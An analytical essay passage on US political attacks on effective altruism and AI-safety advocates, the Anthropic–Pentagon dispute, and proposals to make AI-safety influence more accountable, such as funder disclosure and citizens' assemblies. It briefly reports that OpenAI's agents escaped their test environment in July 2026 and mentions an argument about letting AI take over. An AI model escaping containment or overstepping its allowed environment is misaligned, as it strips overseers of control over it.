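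The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after they had taken two of the three measures. Its lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. Their remaining argument was that Anthropic had forfeited the government's "trust" by its hostile manner in the press. Lin pointed out that days before labelling the company a threat, Hegseth had proposed using an emergency law that would have treated it as essential to national security. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes. The ruling was about Anthropic's speech, so it doesn't settle whether officials believed what they said about effective altruism. But it is a good reason to be sceptical of the security argument they made alongside those claims.

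The dispute wasn't over at the end of August. The government was expected to appeal, and Anthropic was still fighting a separate Pentagon designation under another statute, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In that case, an appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the label, Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

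Congress has mostly focused on targets other than effective altruism. In June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on opposition to American data centres, and on 21 July six Republican members of the House made a similar request in a letter from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026). Both letters name Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai who funds left-wing groups. The closest precedent is Ted Cruz's 2024 request that the department investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) criticises the centre for lobbying federal officials and co-hosting a conference in San Francisco. The centre began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so this request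 did involve the effective altruism network.

No subpoena, hearing or prosecution aimed at an effective altruist organisation seems to have become public by early December 2026, but the movement has reason to be nervous. In mid-September, two days after Trump warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" who oppose AI and data centres, the Justice Department told the public that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public activity must notify the government. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, infers that the notice is aimed at AI's opponents, though it identifies no particular protests.

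The other reason is a tax-agency task force set up under a 2025 presidential memorandum on political violence. FIRE's *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech* says the task force's work includes at least four criminal investigations and referrals of tax-exempt groups for audit. Nobody outside the government knows who the targets are, and nothing known connects them with AI. But most AI-safety organisations are tax-exempt, and a director who has read Trump's posts might reasonably decide to say less.

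### The argument without the insults

Officials have never set out their case in order. The best version that can be built from their material goes like this:

1. A small network of donors, colleagues and friends trained, funded or employed many of the people who now warn about AI.
2. The network reasons from values that most Americans don't share, such as the great weight that longtermists give to people who may never exist.
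3. The public hears the warnings as the separate judgements of many experts.
4. Acting on them could cost Americans a great deal, including the lead over China.
5. So officials should discount the apparent consensus, and make the network prove its case as any other interest group would have to.

The evidence for the first step is good. The second is only partly right, since people can fear AI without being longtermists. The third is also partly right. Advocates who knew one another did amplify Coxon's resignation, but Musk, Altman and Hinton don't all belong to one network. The campaign hasn't supplied the argument that the fourth step needs. Most proposals for a slowdown, including Anthropic's, depend on other countries agreeing to it, so officials would have to explain why a verified agreement would give China the lead.

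The conclusion is still fairly sensible, and it would apply equally to chipmakers and investors. But the president went much further and called the danger a hoax.

Proof that experts coordinated their warnings can remove most of the force of their consensus, but it doesn't show that the danger is a hoax. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real (odds of 1 to 9), and that an expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real. If ten experts warn you independently, each doubles the odds, which become 1,024 to 9, or about 99%. If you then learn that all ten were repeating one teacher, their warnings count only once, and the odds fall to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If the teacher would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, you are back at 10%, and proof of coordination can't take you any lower. Calling the danger a hoax requires evidence about AI, which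 a list of who funded whom doesn't provide.

The memo also mixes its relevant points with others that are there to disgust the reader.

| What the memo brings up | Bearing on AI policy |
|---|---|
| The network built the "AI-doom pipeline" | Real: it affects how many independent warnings there are |
| The "Anthropic knot" | Real: family ties and shares can bias judgement |
| Future people over the living | Some: it affects how much present benefit someone would give up |
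| Machine minds over Americans | Some, but it points the other way |
| Foreigners over citizens | Little: this is mostly about where to give money |
| Shrimp, veganism, abortion | None |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Little: he is in prison, and the memo doesn't tie him to the rest |

The line about machine minds is the most interesting. Someone who thinks AI systems' interests might outweigh ours could be dangerous to put in charge of AI policy. Hendrycks makes that argument about utilitarians at AI companies and concludes that they are too willing to let AI take over. The memo uses the same belief to discredit people for being too afraid of AI.

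Whether someone cares about shrimp has no bearing on whether OpenAI's agents escaped in July. The private lives of AI's critics are just as irrelevant to whether their claims about AI are true. The New York Post ran a story about the romantic partner of Nate Soares, who heads MIRI and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Mother Jones says the story barely discussed his work, so a reader could form a strong opinion of Soares without being able to judge whether he was right.

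### Where a belief comes from

Judging a belief false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Alan Turing warned in the 1950s that machines might come to dominate people, as Singer notes, and effective altruism did not exist then. An AI system would be just as likely to break out of its test environment if the movement had never existed. Even The Stanford Review concedes that the effective altruists' recommendations "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk".

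A belief's origin matters when you can't check the belief yourself and have to rely on the people who hold it. Most voters and most members of Congress are in that position. They can't read the test logs, so they shouldn't be expected to ignore the source and consider only the argument. They can reasonably ask whether the witnesses are independent, what each stands to gain, and which people with other opinions never got a grant.

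How much to discount a claim should therefore depend on how easily it can be checked. The report of the July escape needs very little discounting, because OpenAI disclosed the escape against its own interest and two outside groups reviewed a large set of records. A researcher's estimate that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone should be discounted much more, because it rests mostly on judgement, which the researcher's friends may have influenced. The administration discounted all claims without distinguishing between them.

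The administration also applied its argument about funding to only one side. If a grant from Moskovitz is a reason to doubt a researcher, then Nvidia's revenue is a reason to doubt Huang. Trump called the danger a hoax while talking to Huang.

### The replies from Singer, Robinson and Anthropic

Singer thinks the memo exaggerates his importance and digs up his most controversial opinions on matters outside effective altruism, without explaining his reasons for them or showing that they influenced the movement. He also cites a 2024 survey that asked about 1,850 people who identified with the movement how to divide its resources. Relieving the present suffering of people and animals was favoured by 61%, and 35% favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. The charge of putting "future hypothetical people over the living" therefore fits about a third of them, although Singer adds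 that concern about AI has grown a lot since.

He also says that he has never been an AI doomer and has often complained about the attention some effective altruists give to extinction. The memo's chief philosopher therefore disagrees with the part of the movement that annoys the president. This is a strong reply to the memo but a weaker one to the argument about networks, because a third of a rich movement can greatly influence AI policy.

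Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that it could explain better how it handles trade-offs. He saw the attention as a chance to open up. He also said, correctly, that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, but this doesn't settle the question of AI safety's influence. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, even if that means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". But without a leader, nobody can answer for the whole movement, which is a large part of what critics object to.

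Anthropic has responded by denying that it belongs to the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that Claude follows, has said effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei says he isn't part of the movement either.

Still, Anthropic's ties to effective altruism are well documented, especially Karnofsky's marriage into the Amodei family and the early investments by Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. The Stanford Review adds that Christiano was once Dario Amodei's roommate, and Scribner cites Time, which found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's first staff and funders.

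Both sets of facts can be true, because a person can live with effective altruists, marry into their circle, take their money and share their fears without accepting their philosophy of charity. But there is little point in arguing about who belongs to a movement with no membership roll. It would be more useful for Anthropic's leaders to say which of the movement's ideas shaped the company and which they reject. Without that, their denials sound a little evasive, which helps the memo's case.

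### Woke models and investors in the White House

The administration had already claimed that a different ideology had captured AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order cited an AI model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers. The budget office followed with guidance to agencies in December.

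The complaint was fair, and it concerned a real product. If a company's staff mostly share one outlook on race and gender, its models may present that outlook to millions of people as neutral fact, which fits the definition of ideological capture fairly well. The charge is weaker in one respect, because an AI company, unlike a ministry, has no general duty to weigh rival views, and unhappy customers can switch. The government can fairly insist on accuracy in what it buys.

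The same test applies to the rules themselves. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favour, and it names no conservative one. Mother Jones describes the requirement as making models match the administration's views on subjects like climate change and transgender identity. If agencies enforce it that way, they will have made one group's worldview the default for federal purchasing in the name of neutrality. A reviewer could check by asking each model about facts the left tends to get wrong and facts the right tends to get wrong, and seeing whether it loses marks for correcting both.

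By 2026 officials had come to use "woke" for any limit that a company places on the government's use of its product, including limits that have nothing to do with race or gender, such as a rule against autonomous killing. In a speech at SpaceX in January, Hegseth promised that "Department of War AI will not be woke", and Angelo (2026) says in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* that the administration has repeatedly condemned AI safeguards in those terms.

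Critics of the administration in turn accuse investors of capturing the White House's AI policy. Formosa Deportiva's *As White House shields the AI gold rush* reports that ventures linked to Trump's sons received a $620 million Pentagon loan and a Marine Corps robotics contract within a year, and that Trump's friend Michael Dell won a Pentagon contract worth nearly $9 billion. Sacks, a venture capitalist, ran AI policy and now co-chairs the president's science council. The article says it isn't clear whether these interests drive the policy.

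Carpenter and Moss would not accept this as proof. It shows motive and benefit, but Republicans' decades-old dislike of regulation and many officials' sincere fear of China are a good rival explanation. Proof would require tying the contracts to a decision that the president would otherwise have made differently. RAND's critics had better evidence of causation.

The treatment of rivals matters most for ideological capture, and there the case against Trump's White House is stronger than the one against Biden's. Biden's order covered civil rights and jobs as well as catastrophic risk. Trump called the opposing view a hoax within days of Amodei's essay. Months earlier, Anthropic's staff had asked about a meeting with the president, and officials advised against it because, as one told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for him.

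Some facts count the other way. Before the February break, Michael and Amodei spent nearly three months exchanging emails and draft contract language, and Lin's order describes them as engaging with the substance. Hegseth told Anthropic directly that its concerns were "understandable". In August the government was still discussing work with the company on its new model, Mythos. Vice President JD Vance has said that some uses of AI carry a "weird spiritual dark energy", which no investor would have told him to say. One view seems to dominate the White House in public while others survive in private, which is perhaps partial capture.

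The president does have one advantage over the AI-safety movement, since people elected him. Voters who dislike his policy can choose another party, but they can't vote Moskovitz out. Winning an election makes a government's decisions legitimate, but it doesn't make its reasoning sound. Nor does it give legitimacy to the memo's author, whom nobody elected or, as far as the public knows, appointed.

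### What the academics would make of it

The campaign and the academic critique have a surprising amount in common. Both describe a small, rich and unrepresentative group with peculiar values, and both express distrust of people who settle moral questions by calculation. The memo's phrase "foreigners over citizens" has a left-wing counterpart in The New Republic, which objects that an effective altruist may call it wrong to pay for job training for former prisoners at home, because the same money would save more children from malaria abroad. It cites Singer's argument that donors shouldn't pay for a blind American's guide dog when treating blindness in poor countries does more good. Many people with no strong politics would still want to pay for the guide dog.

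The administration and academic critics of effective altruism disagree about who belongs to the elite. Gebru and Torres group the people who want AI sooner with the people who fear it, and The New Republic lists Peter Thiel and Elon Musk among those who have embraced and funded parts of the movement. Both men have backed Trump. An academic who accepts this account would see the 2026 quarrel as one between two factions of the same wealthy circle, with the Pentagon taking a side.

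These critics also want opposite remedies. Cremer and Kemp consider the study of extinction vital and want more kinds of people to take part in it. AI-ethics researchers want stricter rules for the companies, especially about harms to people now. The administration wants few rules about either extinction or present harms. Trump wrote in September that the "only control or 'guardrails'" AI needs is a strong and smart president, which is close to a pure example of what Lafont means by blind deference. His claim also somewhat resembles that of the vanguard in Sankar's comparison, yet his officials now defend him with the academics' complaint about unaccountable elites.

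## Proposals for making AI-safety influence more accountable

Critics of the AI-safety movement, some of them members, have proposed changes that would apply whoever is in office, from publishing who pays whom to letting randomly chosen citizens decide how a foundation spends its money. Driving effective altruists out of Washington wouldn't by itself make their successors easier to check. The proposals address different complaints, and only a few have been tried.

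### Publishing who pays

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it addresses the complaint that nobody knows who is behind the advice. Cremer's list of reforms for funders, *EA Structural Reforms*, would have every effective altruist institution name its funders on its website and every grantmaker report its conflicts of interest in detail.

That would have changed little in the case of the congressional fellows, because Horizon's grants and the fellows' names were already public, though in different places. A more useful rule would require fellows to state in their email signatures who pays them. Think tanks that send officials draft text could also disclose this, and name the funder, on the day the policy appears. The public would then have learned of RAND's drafts when Biden issued his 2023 executive order, instead of six weeks later.

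A disclosure rule would have to identify the original donor, because nearly half the grant money in Horizon's tax records came through funds that don't have to name their donors. Naming every donor would go too far, because disclosure can expose people to retaliation, as the Supreme Court recognized in NAACP v. Alabama. A threshold of, say, $50,000 would protect most of the people at risk.

Disclosure has a drawback that its supporters rarely mention. The policy writer Anton Leicht reported in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, in September 2025, that senior officials were watching the movement's funding and readily dismissing advice they could link to its main donors. A list of funders gives officials who want to ignore good advice an excuse to do so. Disclosure is probably still worthwhile, but this risk is a reason to apply the rule as strictly to advisers paid by Nvidia as to those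 paid by Moskovitz.

Disclosure also does not reduce the influence. Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, would bar fellows from working on any issue in which their funders have an interest. This would remove the conflict, but also some of Congress's scarce knowledge of AI. Congress could hire its own experts instead. Thirty specialists at $200,000 each would cost $6 million a year, and their jobs would not depend on outside grants.

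### The price of criticism

Disclosing grants doesn't help much if the people who depend on them are afraid to criticise the donors. When Cremer and Kemp released their paper in December 2021, Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. They had shown drafts to about 20 reviewers, picking roughly half because they expected them to be sceptical, and released the twenty-eighth version.

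According to Cremer, some reviewers insisted that the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism, then tried to stop the paper from being published. Senior scholars said privately that people who criticised central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked Cremer and her co-author but asked not to be named. She said the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

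Cremer's account is first-hand, but it describes private conversations with people she doesn't name, and she said that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. It contains no case of a funder punishing anyone, though fear of losing a grant can silence researchers even when it is mistaken. On the other side, William MacAskill replied on the Forum that he was sorry and would be excited to fund in-depth criticism. Readers have also downloaded the original version of Cremer and Kemp's paper more than 4,400 times.

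Cremer's list of proposals includes legal and financial help for whistleblowers and a separate foundation to investigate effective altruism and other philanthropy. The Forum post *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* calls whistleblower protection obviously worth having and expresses surprise that effective altruists discussed these reforms so little after FTX collapsed.

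The list would also have every institution halve its reliance on effective altruist money within five years, so that it has to convince outsiders that its work is good. This could backfire in AI safety. Governments might replace some of the money, but much of the rest would probably come from people who work at AI companies, and Williams and others already think the movement depends on them too much.

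Someone writing on the Forum as Open Philanthropy's donor suggested a milder remedy, an appeals board for people who allege retaliation or a conflict of interest. The foundation would keep its formal power but would have strong reasons to defer to the board. The commenter thought the Forum served this purpose in the meantime. That is doubtful, because the people Cremer describes were afraid to post there under their own names.

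### Voting on grants

Cremer's most ambitious proposal is for effective altruists to make their funding decisions collectively within five years. They would begin with small pots of money in a safe cause area and compare several ways of voting, each of which would give experts a say. Random samples of members would also review the decisions of an existing grant committee. The proposal responds to the complaint that a single foundation decides what most of a field works on.

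*Funding by voting*, a post by someone who disclosed a financial link to an Open Philanthropy grantee, gives the standard objection to deciding grants by vote. It takes many hours to judge whether, say, more money could prevent civil wars. No single vote is likely to change the result, so few voters will put in the hours, while a professional grantmaker has a reputation to protect. One reply was that the voters needn't be effective altruists. The people a grant is supposed to help have a strong reason to study it, although this is little help when the grant is for people who haven't been born.

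A commenter who had defended Cremer and Kemp against other critics raised a different objection, that collective control would make bold bets impossible and could never find neglected causes. Suppose that one grant in ten returns a hundred times its cost and the other nine return nothing. Together they return ten times what they cost, but voters who look back after a year will see mostly failures and may move the money somewhere safer. A neglected cause will tend to lose a vote because most people don't yet think it deserves money, and AI safety would almost certainly have lost one in 2010.

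This objection applies much more strongly to majority voting than to other ways of sharing control. If 50 people each controlled a fiftieth of the budget, a strange idea would need one backer instead of 26. Lechterman's vouchers would work in roughly this way. Such an arrangement might fund more bold projects than a foundation whose staff share an outlook.

The money also belongs to the donors, who may stop giving if they lose control of it. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* accepts more community input into EA Funds, which the community runs, but not into the private foundations.

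Forum users already hold a small election each year to divide a pot of donations. According to *Donation Election 2025 winners* (2025), 314 people voted on how to divide about $15,200. An animal welfare fund got $6,694, and a charity for farmed shrimp and the Against Malaria Foundation got $4,260 each. The winners in *2024 Donation Election results* (2024) were the same two animal groups and Rethink Priorities.

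No specialist AI-safety organisation won in either year, so even voters who know the movement well might spend its money differently from its largest funder, though they may just have thought that AI safety already had enough funding. The sums are also tiny, and a vote among effective altruists can't answer the complaint that effective altruists decide too much.

### Fifty Austrians and €25 million

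Another commenter on the Forum suggested that Open Philanthropy let a citizens' assembly allocate its budget for existential risk, with the foundation's staff briefing the members. The commenter argued that if longtermists' reasoning is strong enough to support such unusual claims, they should be able to convince a random group of people. A sceptic predicted that money for AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war would fall, and thought the experiment too expensive to run with that money. The commenter replied that this objection assumes the present grants are right.

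No AI-safety funder seems to have let a citizens' panel allocate its grants, but an Austrian heiress, Marlene Engelhorn, has done something close. The Nation (2024) reported that her team wrote to 10,000 randomly selected Austrians in January 2024. The letter included a survey, mostly about demographics, that also asked whether the country's wealth was fairly distributed. People who returned it could join a council of 50, which would decide without her how to give away €25 million of her inheritance.

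The council met over six weekends between March and June. According to Haselmayer and Schindler's *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* (2024), the money was in a trust account before the council began, and the council's rules excluded little beyond unconstitutional or inhumane causes, profit-making and political parties. Members received €1,200 a weekend, against €100 for members of Austria's climate assembly. With full attendance, these payments would total €360,000, or 1.4% of the sum they were giving away, excluding travel and staff costs.

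The council divided the money among 77 organisations working on the environment, education, integration, health and social problems, according to Gulf News' *Who will receive the 25 million euros inherited by Austrian heiress*. The decision took effect because the money was already available. Governments often ignore the advice of citizens' assemblies, and Haselmayer and Schindler point out that even an official mandate doesn't guarantee action.

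A lottery removes only some of the bias in who takes part. Every member who answered the opening questionnaire said the subject was important to them, and 43% said the payment mattered too. The evaluation may understate any discontent, because the council commissioned it and only 39 of the 50 members answered the final questionnaire. Otto Brenner Stiftung, a German foundation, found that press coverage was often superficial and dwelt on Engelhorn more than on inequality. If Moskovitz set up a similar council, the press would probably focus on him too.

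Engelhorn also chose the subject. Similarly, a foundation that asked 50 strangers how to spend an AI-safety budget would already have decided that the money should go to AI safety. But it could still learn, using a twentieth of its budget, whether ordinary people find the case for AI safety convincing after weeks of briefing.

### Asking citizens about AI policy

Cremer and Kemp want to go beyond grants and have deliberative assemblies consider recommendations for reducing existential risk. A broader group of ordinary citizens would then have to approve the recommendations, because those citizens will bear the risk. Cremer and Kemp also want a wider range of people in the field, whose upper ranks they describe as full of analytic philosophers. They expect voters to restrain the field, since hardly anyone would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds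 of settling the galaxy.

Requiring AI-safety researchers to get citizens' approval before lobbying would meet the objection that a uniform group of experts goes straight to ministers. But if the researchers had to wait while chipmakers went on lobbying, ministers would hear only from the chipmakers. It would work better to require officials to consult a citizens' assembly before adopting any major AI rule, whoever proposed it. The main drawback is delay. The Austrian council took three months, while the first bill responding to the July 2026 escape appeared in two days, so urgent rules would need an exception with an end date.

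*The Odyssean Process* sets out one design for a citizens' assembly. Experts would first identify the main trends and uncertainties. About 100 citizens would then state their values and work with the experts on plans that would work in several possible futures. The method has not yet been tried.

In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran the best-known exercise on AI with published numbers. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly matched to the population by age, sex, income and region, and asked them what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic's staff had written, but the public put more weight on impartiality and accessibility.

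Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles gathered from a thousand Americans. It showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on the staff's principles, and did about as well at language and maths. The company later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The public's input therefore had a small effect, and Anthropic decided how much. Anthropic also chose the question, and the participants were not asked whether companies should be building such systems.

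### Better decisions, or a right to a say

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish two arguments for more public control. The instrumental argument is that public control leads to better results. The other is that people have a right to a say in rules that others impose on them, however well the rules work.

The mathematical argument that voting gives better results is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more reliable. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time. Voters who took their opinion from the same headline aren't independent, so a hundred of them may be no more reliable than a few independent voters. Steingrüber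 and Baum add that the theorem can also be applied to a panel of experts, and that it assumes there is a right answer. People who want a vote because nobody can be sure what is right may find that assumption hard to accept.

The case for a right to a say rests mainly on coercion. Steingrüber and Baum think its defenders have to show four things:

1. The rules really do coerce people.
2. Nothing else justifies the coercion.
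3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Experts couldn't avoid the coercion in some other way.

They find problems with all four when the rules are a chatbot's values, but the argument is stronger for a law, because nobody can opt out of it.

The two reasons can support different choices when experts and the public disagree. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Suppose a panel of safety researchers ranks it first, and a government has time to pass only one law.

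If the goal is good results, the government should ask who is more likely to be right about each part of the problem. Researchers probably know more about whether a model could escape, while ordinary people know more about what losing a job does to a family. The researchers' agreement should also count for less than their number suggests, because many of them read the same forums and have the same funders.

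If people have a right to a say, researchers can't impose a law to prevent human extinction from AI, even if they are right about the need for it. They can argue for the law as hard as they like, but if the public hears the case and rejects it, they have to accept defeat and try again. The same right protects people who are afraid of AI. Nobody asked them whether a company may run a risk of killing them, so that right supports public control over the companies as much as over their critics.

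| Question | Who probably judges it better | Who has the better claim to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a model to escape? | Researchers, if outsiders can check their work | Nobody, because it is a matter of fact |
| How much growth is worth giving up for safety? | No group is clearly better | The public |
| Which harms should the law tackle first? | Each side knows things the other doesn't | The public |
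| Which tests should a model have to pass? | Researchers | Officials whom voters can remove |

Accountability is hardest when an informed public still rejects a safety proposal. Someone who cares only about results should override the public if they are confident enough, which is what critics fear longtermists will do. But if people have a right to a say, their decision should stand, except perhaps briefly in an emergency.

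### Whether to build a mass movement

Citizens' assemblies are small, and some campaigners want to involve millions. Transformer argued in spring 2026 that AI safety had shut the public out by design and left industry lobbyists and populists to fill the gap. Voters in an NBC News poll felt worse about AI than about ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Their reasons were mostly jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and Transformer suggested that joining campaigns on these issues may be the only way to get existential risk onto the agenda. A broader movement would also bring in people the field lacks, including women, who were more than twice as concerned about AI as men in the 2025 poll.

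Leicht thinks deliberately building such a movement would do more harm than good. Movements need simple, lasting demands, but the best safety policy keeps changing. He says a movement founded to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because they could count deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. More popular causes would therefore take over the movement.

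He also worries about losing the public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws out of a bill, and he thinks they did so because they believed the opposition was genuine. A politician who hears from 5,000 protesters cares less about their 5,000 votes than about the wider mood they suggest, and they are weak evidence of that mood if somebody paid for the protest.

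Events since then partly bear him out. Humans First did attract the charge of astroturfing. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack, but anyone who wants to blame campaigners for violence can now cite the connection. Transformer argues instead that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and notes that decades of climate protest led to little violence against oil executives. But Sacks was blaming Americans' distrust of AI on rich donors before Humans First existed, so restraint might not have protected the movement from the charge of astroturfing.

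Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with work on laws against sexual images of children. It is easier to check whether such groups represent their members accurately, but if the same few donors fund them all, officials will still count them as more independent voices than they are. The Stanford Review accused Encode of belonging to such a network.

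John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk for a general audience, told Leicht that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who hears about the greatest threat to their families. Leicht answered that anyone may take part, and that he objects only to deliberately cultivating participation as a strategy. He added that if the public is as worried as Sherman thinks, nobody needs to build a movement.

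From the standpoint of consent, the drift that Leicht fears is the best sign that a movement belongs to its members. People who join because of superintelligence should be able to vote to campaign about jobs instead. A funded movement that only asks for what its funders wanted at the start repeats the elite problem with more people. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Forum, recommends going to town halls, unions and churches and talking to people there as equals, while being open about having an agenda. Treating people as equals also means letting them change that agenda. Members would need to elect the leaders and pay enough of the costs for the movement to survive a dispute with its donors. If the members of Humans First voted to stop campaigning on the approval of AI models and fight only data centres, the group's independence would depend on whether it could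 still pay its staff.
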